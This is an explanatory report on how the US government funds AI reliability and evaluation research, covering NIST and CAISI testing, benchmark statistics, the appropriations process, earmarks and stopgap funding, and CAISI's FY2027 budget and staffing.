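# Federal funding of AI reliability and evaluation science in the United States

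## What AI evaluation research is and which parts of government pay for it

The United States government pays for research on whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems work dependably and on how to test them. No single programme covers the field. The money comes mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory; the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research; the research agencies of the military and the intelligence services; and the Energy Department.

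Reliability, in the broad sense, is how consistently a system performs as intended, including under conditions its makers did not build or test it for. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) follows an international standard that defines reliability over a given period and under given conditions, and uses "robustness" for the ability to keep performing when circumstances vary. The broad sense covers both. Evaluation science is research on how to measure what an AI system can do, how often it fails and how far anyone can trust a test result. Much of it concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A testbed is a physical or virtual facility for repeatable tests of AI systems, such as a driving simulator or a mock computer network where a hacking agent can do no harm.

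On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", so recent federal documents use the new terms. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit that tests advanced models, accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Hendrix (2026) traces the history of the renaming campaign in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

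### What the money buys

Some federal money pays for basic research on why AI systems fail. In 2023 NSF and the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures called for proposals under the programme *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Developers ordinarily score a machine-learning system on a fixed test set, but a good score offers little assurance once the system meets conditions without precedent. NSF wanted methods that would still work in those conditions. They could generate realistic but pessimistic test data, detect odd behaviour while a system is running, or inspect its internal logic for faults that testing from outside would miss. NSF ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy. Research of this kind produces a theory or a technique rather than an assessment of a particular product.

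Tests of particular systems produce an overall judgment. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. It combined the scores using item response theory, a technique from school examinations, which treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model succeeds is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The logistic function σ equals one half when ability matches difficulty and rises towards one as ability increasingly exceeds difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that, on this scale, the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level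 with models only two months old.

Research on test methods studies the tests themselves. For example, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) starts from an ambiguity in the ordinary benchmark score. The score can measure how well a model does on the particular items in the test, or how well it would do on the wider set of similar items. NIST calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. They need different error calculations, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

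NIST then fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks to separate variation between questions from variation in repeated answers to the same question. A set of the models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid, but their results varied in different ways. On the tables, a model's answers to any one question were fairly steady, and its results varied more between questions. On the arguments, its answers to the same question varied more between attempts. A user could in principle learn which table problems to keep away from the model, but would find that much harder with the arguments.

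A benchmark may also not measure what its name suggests. Mathematical skill, for example, cannot be measured directly in a model and has to be inferred from its behaviour on tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies an old idea from psychology to this problem. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other (convergent validity), and scores for supposedly different skills should not track each other as closely (discriminant validity). Many benchmarks have never had to pass such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found such gaps to be widespread. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites the review's findings that only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and that 27% relied at least partly on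 items that were convenient to collect. The differences these benchmarks report may well be real, but readers often cannot tell.

A February 2026 Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would require CAISI to test how well existing metrics and evaluations work, alongside its assessments of AI systems.

### What 90 out of 100 means

Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 test items. The textbook error bar takes the observed pass rate p = 0.9 and the number of items n = 100 and computes

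p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The square root comes to 0.03, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 84.1% to 95.9%. This formula assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which holds well for thousands of items and badly for a few dozen. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small test results with known true pass rates. At 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time. If a model passes every item, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though the true pass rate is still uncertain.

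They recommend either a simple Bayesian calculation or an interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Wilson's version, which NIST's *Confidence intervals* page sets out for engineers, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a model passes 90 of 100 test items, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its pass rate is 82.6% to 94.5%. With 900 passes in 1,000, the interval narrows to between 88.0% and 91.7%, which is one reason large test sets are worth paying for. If a rival model passes 85 of 100, the gap is 5 points with a margin of about 9 either way (treating the two results as independent), so the result does not establish which model is better.

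The interval describes what NIST calls generalized accuracy. It accounts only for chance in which 100 items the tester drew from a larger pool, and other errors can be bigger.

Test questions may not represent the task a model will be used for. A medical model that correctly answers 90 of 100 licensing-exam questions has shown that it can answer exam questions, but not that it can assess patients. NIST therefore asks testers to pair any accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use. A test set also provides less information than its size suggests when its questions are related. If ten questions all concern one passage of text, a model that misreads the passage may fail all ten.

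Items may also have leaked into the model's training data. If 30 of the 100 items leaked and the model passed all 30 from memory, then it passed only 60 of the 70 fresh items. That is 86%, with a confidence interval of 75.7% to 92.1%, but a tester who doesn't know about the leak would still report 90%. NIST opened a programme in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation, that keeps test data out of developers' reach, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 are consistent with leaks but don't prove them. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, the model scored 90% against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, it scored 44% against 78%. Leaked items could explain the wider gap on the private test, but so could a public test that has become too easy to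 tell strong models apart, or a difference in skill between answering science questions and moving software from one language to another.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an agent performs when conditions change, such as when someone rewords the instructions, a database returns its columns in another order, or a connection times out. It calculates robustness by dividing the score under altered conditions by the original score, so a fall from 90% to 72% gives 0.8. It also measures consistency, by running each task many times. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency q, its consistency on that task is (2q − 1)², and the paper averages this over all tasks. Two agents can both score 90% on 100 tasks and differ in consistency. If one passes the same 90 tasks on every run and fails the same ten, its consistency is 1, and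 an employer could plan around its failures. If the other has a 90% chance of passing each task, its consistency is 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released over two years. Those models predate the releases of autumn 2026, so the size of the gap today is uncertain, but there is still reason to measure reliability separately. NIST had earlier begun to study how AI performance in tests differs from performance in use, through a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. The programme was to combine model testing, red-teaming (in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave) and field tests (NIST, 2024).

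### How the government pays

This spending involves two kinds of law. An authorization creates a programme or permits spending up to a set sum, but doesn't provide the money. An appropriation provides the money, normally for one fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the year in which it ends. A programme can therefore be authorized for years without receiving any money, and the White House and Congress contest the amounts every year.

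An agency can spend its money in several ways, which differ mainly in how much control it keeps. It keeps the most when its own staff do the work in its own laboratories, as at NIST, because managers choose the question and the method and can change both halfway through. A federal laboratory can also share work with a partner under a cooperative research and development agreement. The laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but cannot give the partner money. CAISI has signed such an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit.

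Under a contract, an agency buys a specified product or service for its own use. It writes the requirements, checks the work against them and can refuse to pay for work that falls short. Defence research agencies also use "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most procurement rules and leave more room to negotiate terms.

With a grant, the researchers propose the project, and the agency has most of its influence before it makes the award, when it can set detailed requirements. For example, NSF's 2023 call required applicants to state in plain English what they meant by safety and list the conditions under which it would hold. Larger projects also had to include experiments on an actual system. After the award, the researchers run the project. A cooperative agreement is similar, except that the agency expects to take a substantial part in the work, for instance by approving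 each stage or placing its own scientists on the team.

In a prize competition, the agency publishes a goal and rules, pays whoever meets them, and leaves the method to the competitors. The organisers of an AI prize need a fair and repeatable test before they can name a winner, so part of the money spent on the prize goes to evaluation work.

| Agency | Kind of work | Usual way of paying |
|---|---|---|
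| NIST, including CAISI | Test methods, shared benchmarks, tests of particular models | Own staff and laboratories; agreements with outside partners |
| NSF | Basic research at universities | Grants; cooperative agreements for large centres |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | High-risk research for the military | Contracts, other transactions, prizes |
| Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) | Research for the intelligence agencies | Contracts |
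| Other Defense Department offices | Trials of systems that the military means to use | Own staff; contracts |
| Energy Department | Testing for science, energy and nuclear security | National laboratories, most of which contractors run; grants |
| Health agencies | Testing of medical AI | Grants and cooperative agreements; own laboratories |

Agencies' roles in evaluation overlap. According to NIST, CAISI develops and runs evaluations with other parts of government, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence community. Other agencies take part because they use the results or have security expertise. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to work together, in consultation with NIST, on the secure deployment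 of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time.

### Why a government might pay for work that companies also do

AI companies test their own models, often at great expense, and publish some of their methods. The argument for public funding therefore depends on companies leaving some evaluation work undone.

Government may be able to provide disinterested measurement. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. The Federation is advocating for such a clearinghouse, but the DeepSeek case gives its argument some support, since the developer chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its set before seeing the results. A government can also get access that a university cannot. According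 to NIST, CAISI can examine models before their release under voluntary agreements with the leading developers, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, by the time it announced new agreements in May 2026.

Companies do some research on test methods, but probably less than its value to everyone would justify. A better way to compute error bars, for example, helps every developer and buyer, and the company that paid for it could hardly charge them all. The case for public funding is weaker for routine product testing, because the developer bears much of the cost of a failure and so has its own reasons to test.

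A publicly funded tester is not necessarily independent. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, compared AI testing with the government's car crash tests, whose results federal researchers share with the public and use in setting national standards. AI developers take part in testing voluntarily. The same story reported on 8 November that officials had asked CAISI's leaders to answer informally to a White House office, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But on 24 November the centre asked for public comment on a draft about test methods, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

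## How the White House and Congress set the amounts each year

In the spring of 2026, three NIST budgets were in progress. The executive branch was reviewing the agency's plan for spending its FY2026 money, Congress was about to take up FY2027, and the administration was starting on FY2028. *NIST Budget Update*, by Gates and Szakal (2026), who run the agency's budget and policy offices, describes these overlapping cycles. Officials begin work on a budget roughly eighteen months before its fiscal year starts. Whoever drafted the FY2027 request for AI testing therefore had to guess in 2025 what the government would need to test in the summer of 2027.

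### Priorities from the White House

The White House can influence how research money will be spent before the money is available. In July 2025 it published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommends a research programme led by DARPA, with CAISI and NSF as partners, on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), control, and robustness against deliberate attack. The plan also calls on NIST, the Energy Department, NSF and other science agencies to support the science of measuring AI models. It recommends that the Energy Department and NSF invest in testbeds, and that CAISI bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare evaluation methods.

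The plan includes no dollar amounts. It guides officials who answer to the president, but Congress does not have to fund any of it, and an agency can act on it only with money that Congress has already provided.

The White House also sends the agencies a memo on research priorities each year, written by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The memo for FY2027, dated 23 September 2025, put AI and quantum science first. OSTP has no research programme of its own to fund these priorities. Its whole budget is $8.0 million in FY2025, FY2026 and the FY2027 request, according to a briefing paper for a July hearing (House Science Committee, 2026). Agencies heed the memo mainly because OMB decides what goes into their budget requests.

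### The request

NIST submits its budget request to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it to fit the department's priorities and passes it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Either can cut the request. NSF, an independent agency, submits its request directly to OMB. By law, the president's budget is due on the first Monday in February, but the FY2027 budget came out in April 2026. Once the budget is released, agency officials have to defend the president's figures, even if they originally asked for different amounts.

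For FY2027 the president requested $854 million for NIST, down from the $1.847 billion enacted for FY2026, and $3.96 billion for NSF, down from $8.75 billion. Both are cuts of more than half, and the White House's stated priorities affected the request mostly through which programs were spared. CAISI's budget within NIST would grow from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, an increase that Gates and Szakal tie to the Action Plan. NIST's total laboratory funding would fall by $114.7 million, so the laboratories' other work would lose about $132 million.

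The president's budget request has no legal force, and the FY2026 request was a poor forecast of what Congress would provide. The president asked for $707.2 million for NIST's laboratories, and Congress provided $843.9 million. He also proposed cutting NSF's $9.06 billion budget by more than half (Zhang, 2025, *Where Congress is Splitting from Trump on Science Funding*, American Institute of Physics). Congress cut it by about 3%.

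### The House and Senate bills

The appropriations committees can raise, cut or ignore any figure in the request, but each committee must first divide a limited total among twelve bills. NIST and NSF share a bill with the Justice Department, the Census Bureau and NASA. The Senate version for FY2027 comes to $81.1 billion, including $24.9 billion for NASA and $11.5 billion for the FBI, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. More money for AI testing at NIST has to come from other agencies in the bill. It does not compete directly with AI research at the Defense Department, which has a separate bill. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also cites the coming 2030 census as a reason for substantial extra spending.

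The House committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026) and sent it to the full House two days later as *H.R. 8845* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) is much further behind and released only a staff draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026), on 12 November. The committee has not yet met to consider the draft, which is still dated June with the day left blank.

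Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars. The NIST figures, except the Senate's, come from Gates and Szakal. The NSF figures for FY2026, the request and the House bill come from the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science societies.

| | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill | FY2027 Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
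| NIST laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 | no breakdown |
| NIST manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | no breakdown |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 | no breakdown |
| Earmarks in NIST's budget | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 | no breakdown |
| **NIST total** | **1,157.0** | **1,847.1** | **854.0** | **1,299.8** | **about 1,100** |
| **NSF total** | **about 9,060** | **8,750** | **3,963** | **7,000** | **about 8,800** |

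The House would give NIST $446 million more than the president requested, but $3.8 million less for its laboratories. The extra money would restore $175 million for a programme that helps small manufacturers and add $274.6 million of earmarks. The House committee's Democrats say in their *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* that the laboratory funding is $119 million below the FY2026 level.

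The summaries of the House and Senate bills don't show how much CAISI would get. NIST's June summary of the House bill gives one figure for all laboratory work, and the Senate committee's summary gives one for all of NIST. The opening pages of the Senate's explanatory statement express general support for AI research at NIST and NSF but don't show how much of the CAISI increase, if any, the Senate would grant.

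Final FY2026 funding for NIST's laboratories and NSF was much closer to the Senate's proposals than to the House's. In July 2025, according to Zhang, the Senate proposed level funding for the laboratories and $9 billion for NSF, while the House proposed cutting the laboratories by about 17% and NSF by about 20%. The final act cut the laboratories by 1.5% and gave NSF $8.75 billion. A spending bill ordinarily needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the minority party has to accept it, whereas a House majority can pass one alone. This gives some reason to watch the Senate's numbers more closely, but FY2026 is a single precedent, and the Senate's FY2027 figures have not yet had a committee vote.

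Neither bill is binding, and both expire in early January 2027, when the present Congress ends. The next Congress can reuse the amounts but will have to introduce a new bill.

### Earmarks and the laboratory money

An earmark is money that Congress directs to a named local project, such as a building or equipment at a particular university. Congress often funds such projects through NIST's budget, as APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) explains. NIST's role is then largely to pay out the money. NIST held no competition for its *2026 Congressionally Identified Construction Grant Program* (2026), which funds construction outside NIST, and invited applications only from recipients that Congress had already named.

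NIST's total funding is therefore a poor guide to what the agency can do. The total fell by 21%, from $1,460 million in FY2024 to $1,157 million in FY2025, then rose by 60% to $1,847 million in FY2026. Nearly all of the change came from earmarks, which were $303 million in FY2024, zero in FY2025 and $663.2 million in FY2026. The laboratories received $857.2 million in both FY2024 and FY2025, and Congress cut their funding by $13.25 million, to $843.9 million, in FY2026 even as the total rose.

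Earmarks also make the proposed cut look larger. The president's FY2027 request would reduce NIST's funding by 54% from the full FY2026 total, but by 28% if earmarks are excluded. Funding for the laboratories alone would fall by 14%. The laboratory figure is the relevant one for AI evaluation because that funding pays for CAISI and NIST's other AI researchers.

The two chambers' bills are also hard to compare because the Senate's summary does not show how much of its $1.1 billion is earmarked. If none of it were, and the manufacturing and building lines matched the House's, about $800 million would be left for the laboratories, some $75 million more than in the House bill. If a quarter of the Senate figure were earmarked, the laboratories would get less than under the House bill.

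Earmarks do not necessarily reduce the laboratories' funding dollar for dollar, because without them Congress might have given the money to another agency or not spent it at all. But they let a member vote for a larger NIST budget and secure some of it for their state or district while the research programme shrinks.

### What report language obliges an agency to do

A spending act usually gives an agency a few large sums. Most of the detail is in the report from each committee and, for the final act, a joint explanatory statement from both chambers. Instructions in these documents are called report language, and they don't always specify an amount of money. For example, in its report on the FY2027 bill, the House committee directed NSF to pause new rules on public access to research papers. COSSA quotes the passage in full.

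For FY2026, the joint explanatory statement directed "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's continuing AI research and measurement science, of which "up to $10,000,000" was for expanding the work through CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* reproduces both passages.

"No less than" means that NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. "Up to" means that CAISI's share of that money can be anything from nothing to $10 million. If NIST spends exactly $55 million, its other AI work gets $45 million if CAISI receives the full $10 million, or $53 million if CAISI receives $2 million. The direction therefore sets a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but not for CAISI, although appropriators who single out a centre by name presumably expect it to get something.

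Advocates tend to describe the $10 million ceiling on CAISI's funding as a fixed allocation. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told House appropriators that Congress had provided $55 million "with $10 million allocated" to CAISI. When NIST asked for more money, it counted the centre's existing budget as $11.0 million, slightly above the ceiling.

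Neither phrase is law. *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) arose after the Indian Health Service closed a children's programme that committee reports had repeatedly mentioned. The Supreme Court held that when Congress appropriates a lump sum, committee statements about its use do not legally bind the agency. A court would therefore be very unlikely to order NIST to spend the $55 million on AI.

The explanatory statement is not law, although spending acts often contain a clause that seems to make it so. In a different FY2026 act, for example, Congress gave the explanatory statement the same effect as a joint statement from a conference committee, the body in which the two chambers traditionally settled their differences (Congressional Record, 2026). A conference committee's statement was never law either, so the clause gives the explanatory statement only its customary standing when no conference took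 place.

When Congress wants the amount for part of an appropriation to be legally binding, it writes the amount into the act or has the act refer to a table that lists it. The Senate's FY2027 draft does both. One provision sets aside "not less than $16,400,000" for enforcing trade duties against China, which would be enforceable if enacted. Another would require the Commerce Department to spend its economic development money in the amounts given in a table in the explanatory statement, making that table part of the law. Congress usually secures its earmarks in this second way, so a grant for a named local building can have stronger legal protection than all of NIST's AI research funding.

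Agencies nearly always follow report language because the committees that wrote it will also write next year's bill. The committees also use procedural rules to hold agencies to it. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for FY2027 treats any item with a dollar amount, in the act or in the reports, as a separate programme. Each agency must file an operating plan within 45 days showing those items, and the committee uses that plan as the baseline for judging later shifts of money. The act that funds NIST has long had comparable rules. Under them, NIST could still move its AI money elsewhere, but it would have to notify the committees 15 days before moving more than $500,000 or 10% of a programme's money, whichever is less.

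When an agency's total budget falls, guaranteeing one programme a minimum amount means larger cuts to the others. Gates and Szakal told NIST's advisers in March 2026 that the agency would protect funding for critical and emerging technologies, cybersecurity, communications and its measurement services, and spread the $13.25 million reduction over everything else.

Report language from a single chamber can also take effect. The joint statement in the Congressional Record repeats the usual rule that the House committee's language carries the same weight as the final statement unless that statement says otherwise. A sentence about CAISI in the House report for FY2027 could therefore take effect without anyone in the Senate having written or debated it.

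### From the act to a signed agreement

The president can sign or veto a spending bill but cannot strike out single lines. President Trump signed the FY2026 act for NIST and NSF on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year. Once an act is signed, an agency may not spend more than its appropriation or use it for another purpose, and the executive branch may not withhold the money simply because it disagrees with the programme. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president can ask Congress to cancel an appropriation and withhold the money for 45 days of session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does nothing, he has to release the money.

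The president can block some of the money Congress approves. In March 2025 President Trump eliminated $234 million from NSF's construction budget, as Zhang notes. Congress had labelled the money emergency spending, which an agency can use only if the president also endorses it, and he declined. Regular research funds do not usually carry that label.

More often, the White House controls spending by delaying it. After an act passes, OMB releases the money to each agency in portions, a step called apportionment, and reviews how the agency plans to use it. On 27 March 2026, nine weeks after the signing, Gates and Szakal still listed NIST's FY2026 spending plan as under review in the executive branch. OMB approved an updated apportionment for NIST's research account on 10 April, more than halfway through the fiscal year.

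Money is obligated once the agency makes a binding commitment to spend it, for instance when it signs a contract, awards a grant or owes its staff their salaries. Until then, managers can change how they plan to spend it, within the limits above. After that, the government can recover the money only by ending the agreement, and it usually has to pay for work already done.

How much a delay matters depends on when the money expires. NIST's research appropriation does not expire, so whatever the agency has not obligated by 30 September carries over, and a late plan delays spending but does not reduce the funds. NSF normally has two years to obligate its main research money. An award delayed too long can be lost, so whoever controls the pace of approvals also has some power over the amount of funding.

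### What stopgap laws do to new programmes

No full FY2027 appropriation for NIST or NSF was in place when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026. Congress had instead passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's level. This one runs to 11 December. Kalra (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Congress Punts Government Funding Fight Until After the Midterms*, that a broader package was likely to depend on the election result. If the stopgap lapsed, most work at both agencies would have to stop, because the law forbids them to incur costs without an appropriation. By Trapnell's (2026) count in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, it would be the third lapse of 2026.

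Congress is already working on an extension. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would move the deadline to 19 March 2027. It includes full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans' programmes, but not for NIST, NSF or the other agencies funded in the same appropriations bill. The House was voting on the measure on 9 December, according to *The House tees up a short-term government funding bill* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Newsday. Under the amendment, NIST and NSF would run on stopgap money for the first 170 days of the fiscal year, almost half of it.

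A stopgap protects an agency from a cut the president wants. If NSF's money flowed evenly at the FY2026 rate, the agency would have about $4.1 billion available by 19 March, more than the president requested for the whole year. Congress would have difficulty enacting the request after that.

Continuing resolutions generally bar agencies from starting projects that had no money the year before. CAISI had money in FY2026, so it can continue, but it has no claim to the extra $17 million in the request. NIST could enlarge the centre only by taking funds from its other laboratories, as far as the rules on moving money allow, or by persuading Congress to include an exception in the resolution. It would be rash to hire for a $28 million budget while the centre might receive only $11 million. A newly authorized office would normally have to wait for a full appropriation before it could open.

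There are exceptions, which budget staff call anomalies, and they can be very specific. In the December text, the House adds one project at Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory, to a list of construction projects with special spending authority. The White House had also asked for exceptions, including some for defence, missile defence and wildfires, according to Trapnell. A $17 million testing programme is small enough to be added to such a list without anyone noticing the cost, but somebody with influence over the list has to want it there.

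What either committee wrote about NIST or CAISI for FY2027 would also have no effect until a full act passes, because the clause in the December text that gives effect to an explanatory statement covers only the full-year budgets. A stopgap can also become the budget for the whole year. In FY2025, Congress never finished the regular bills and passed a full-year continuing resolution in March 2025. NIST's laboratories received the same amount as in FY2024, and the earmarks were dropped.

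## What NIST and its AI testing centre do with the money

Congress gave NIST's laboratories $843.9 million for FY2026, including $56 million for AI. About a fifth of the AI money goes to CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, which gets most of the publicity. The rest pays for the kind of measurement research NIST was doing long before chatbots existed.

### From face recognition to frontier models

NIST has compared speech recognition systems since the 1980s. In its face recognition tests, NIST runs companies' software on photographs the companies have never seen. In 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many of them wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, a disparity that individual vendors had little reason to look for.

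The AI Technology Evaluation extends this arrangement to newer models. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026).

Congress widened NIST's job with a 2020 law requiring it to write guidance on the risks of AI. In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary advice for organisations that build or use AI systems. The AI Safety Institute followed in November 2023, days after President Biden ordered agencies to prepare for the dangers of advanced models. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute in FY2024. The institute drafted guidelines for developers on preventing misuse of their models. It and its British counterpart also tested new American models before release and published the results.

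President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as CAISI, saying that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept the voluntary testing and the British partnership but narrowed its focus to risks that a tester can demonstrate, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also took on the job of opposing foreign rules that burden American companies.

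A month later the Action Plan added a large assignment on foreign AI. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre is to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, how widely people adopt foreign systems, the state of international competition, and possible foreign influence through AI. Some of this work is closer to market intelligence than to measurement science.

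### The AI budget line

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the figures below. Dollar amounts are in millions. A full-time equivalent is one person working for a whole year, so two people who each start halfway through the year count as one.

| | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for AI | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Obligations | 38.2 | 70.0 (planned) | 73.0 (planned) |
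| Positions | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| Full-time equivalents | 67 | 82 | 111 |

In FY2025 NIST obligated 75% of the year's AI appropriation, compared with 97% for quantum science and 98% for biotechnology. Vacancies alone can't explain the difference, because AI work had 67 full-time equivalents for 81 positions, or 83%, which matched the average across the laboratories. NIST gives no reason for the difference. The centre's reorganisation in June 2025, with a third of the fiscal year left, may have delayed contracts.

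NIST could carry the unspent part forward, and it planned to obligate $70.0 million in FY2026. The requested $73 million is 30% more than the $56 million Congress appropriated for FY2026, but only 4% more than NIST planned to obligate that year. If Congress appropriates $56 million again, NIST's AI obligations will fall by about a fifth once the carried-over money is gone.

The only programme increase in NIST's request would go entirely to CAISI, adding $16 million to its base of $11 million. The rest of the AI line would stay at about $46 million. Quantum science would lose 32% of its base funding and biotechnology 35%.

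The budget document gives CAISI's new total as $27 million, but the slides that Gates and Szakal presented in June give it as $28 million. The difference probably comes from an inflation adjustment. NIST first raised the AI line from $56.0 million to $56.9 million to cover rising costs, then added $16.1 million for the expansion. The slides' figure seems to include both increases, $17.0 million in all, as growth at CAISI.

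Of the $16 million, $11 million is for rapid testing of American and foreign systems to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million is for research and published evaluations. NIST also breaks the increase down by type of spending. Salaries and benefits for the new staff would take $5.1 million, less than a third of the total. Another $5.1 million would go to research contracts and other services from outside the government, $3.8 million to equipment, communications and utilities, and $0.8 million to grants. NIST does not say in the document how much would pay for computing time, an important cost when the centre has to run large downloaded models on rented processors.

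### Eight reports instead of four

NIST attaches a single performance measure to the request, the number of reports it publishes on its rapid tests and evaluations of frontier models.

| Reports published | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without the increase | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The $16 million increase would yield four extra reports in 2027. That works out to $4 million per report, which is a misleading price, though a member of Congress could fairly ask whether a report is worth that much.

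Dividing the whole increase by the number of published reports wrongly counts the cost of unpublished tests as part of the cost of the reports. Most of the increase is for rapid testing. Only $5 million is for research and published evaluations, and even that pays for more than reports. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only a handful.

The first year is also unusually expensive. NIST expects the 34 new positions to provide only 25 full-time equivalents in 2027 because hiring takes time, but it still has to buy equipment. If the increase stays at $16 million a year, the cost per extra report would fall to $2.3 million by 2031, when there would be seven extra reports, even if the reports themselves had not changed.

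The reports also don't have separate costs, because they share tests. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, about two months later. The capability table for each model has nine benchmarks, and eight of them are the same. Building a private test such as PortBench takes skilled people a long time, but using it on one more model costs far less. The average cost of a report falls as the centre writes more of them, until the tests become too easy or leak and someone has to build new ones.

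Another weakness of using a count of reports as the target is that a short web page earns as much credit as a long study. The count also favours models that anyone can download, because the centre can test those without a developer's consent. The target without the increase is no more than CAISI already does. NIST lists four evaluations of named models in 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A better measure might be how often a report changed a decision by a developer or a government buyer, though NIST would find that much harder to count.

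### Pay

Most of the 34 new positions are for scientists and engineers, at a planned salary of either $143,913 or $169,279. They include five AI evaluations scientists, two senior cyber offense specialists and two posts titled "Member of Technical Staff". OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with NIST for staff, use the same title for their own researchers and engineers.

AI companies seldom disclose what they pay individuals. OpenAI had to when it was purely a non-profit, and its tax filing for 2016 shows more than $1.9 million for Ilya Sutskever, its research director, and more than $800,000 for Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher who had joined only that March. Those sums are about eleven and five times the higher NIST salary. Both men were among the most sought-after people in the field, and the gap would be much smaller for an ordinary evaluation scientist. But the figures are also ten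 years old, from before AI companies had much to sell.

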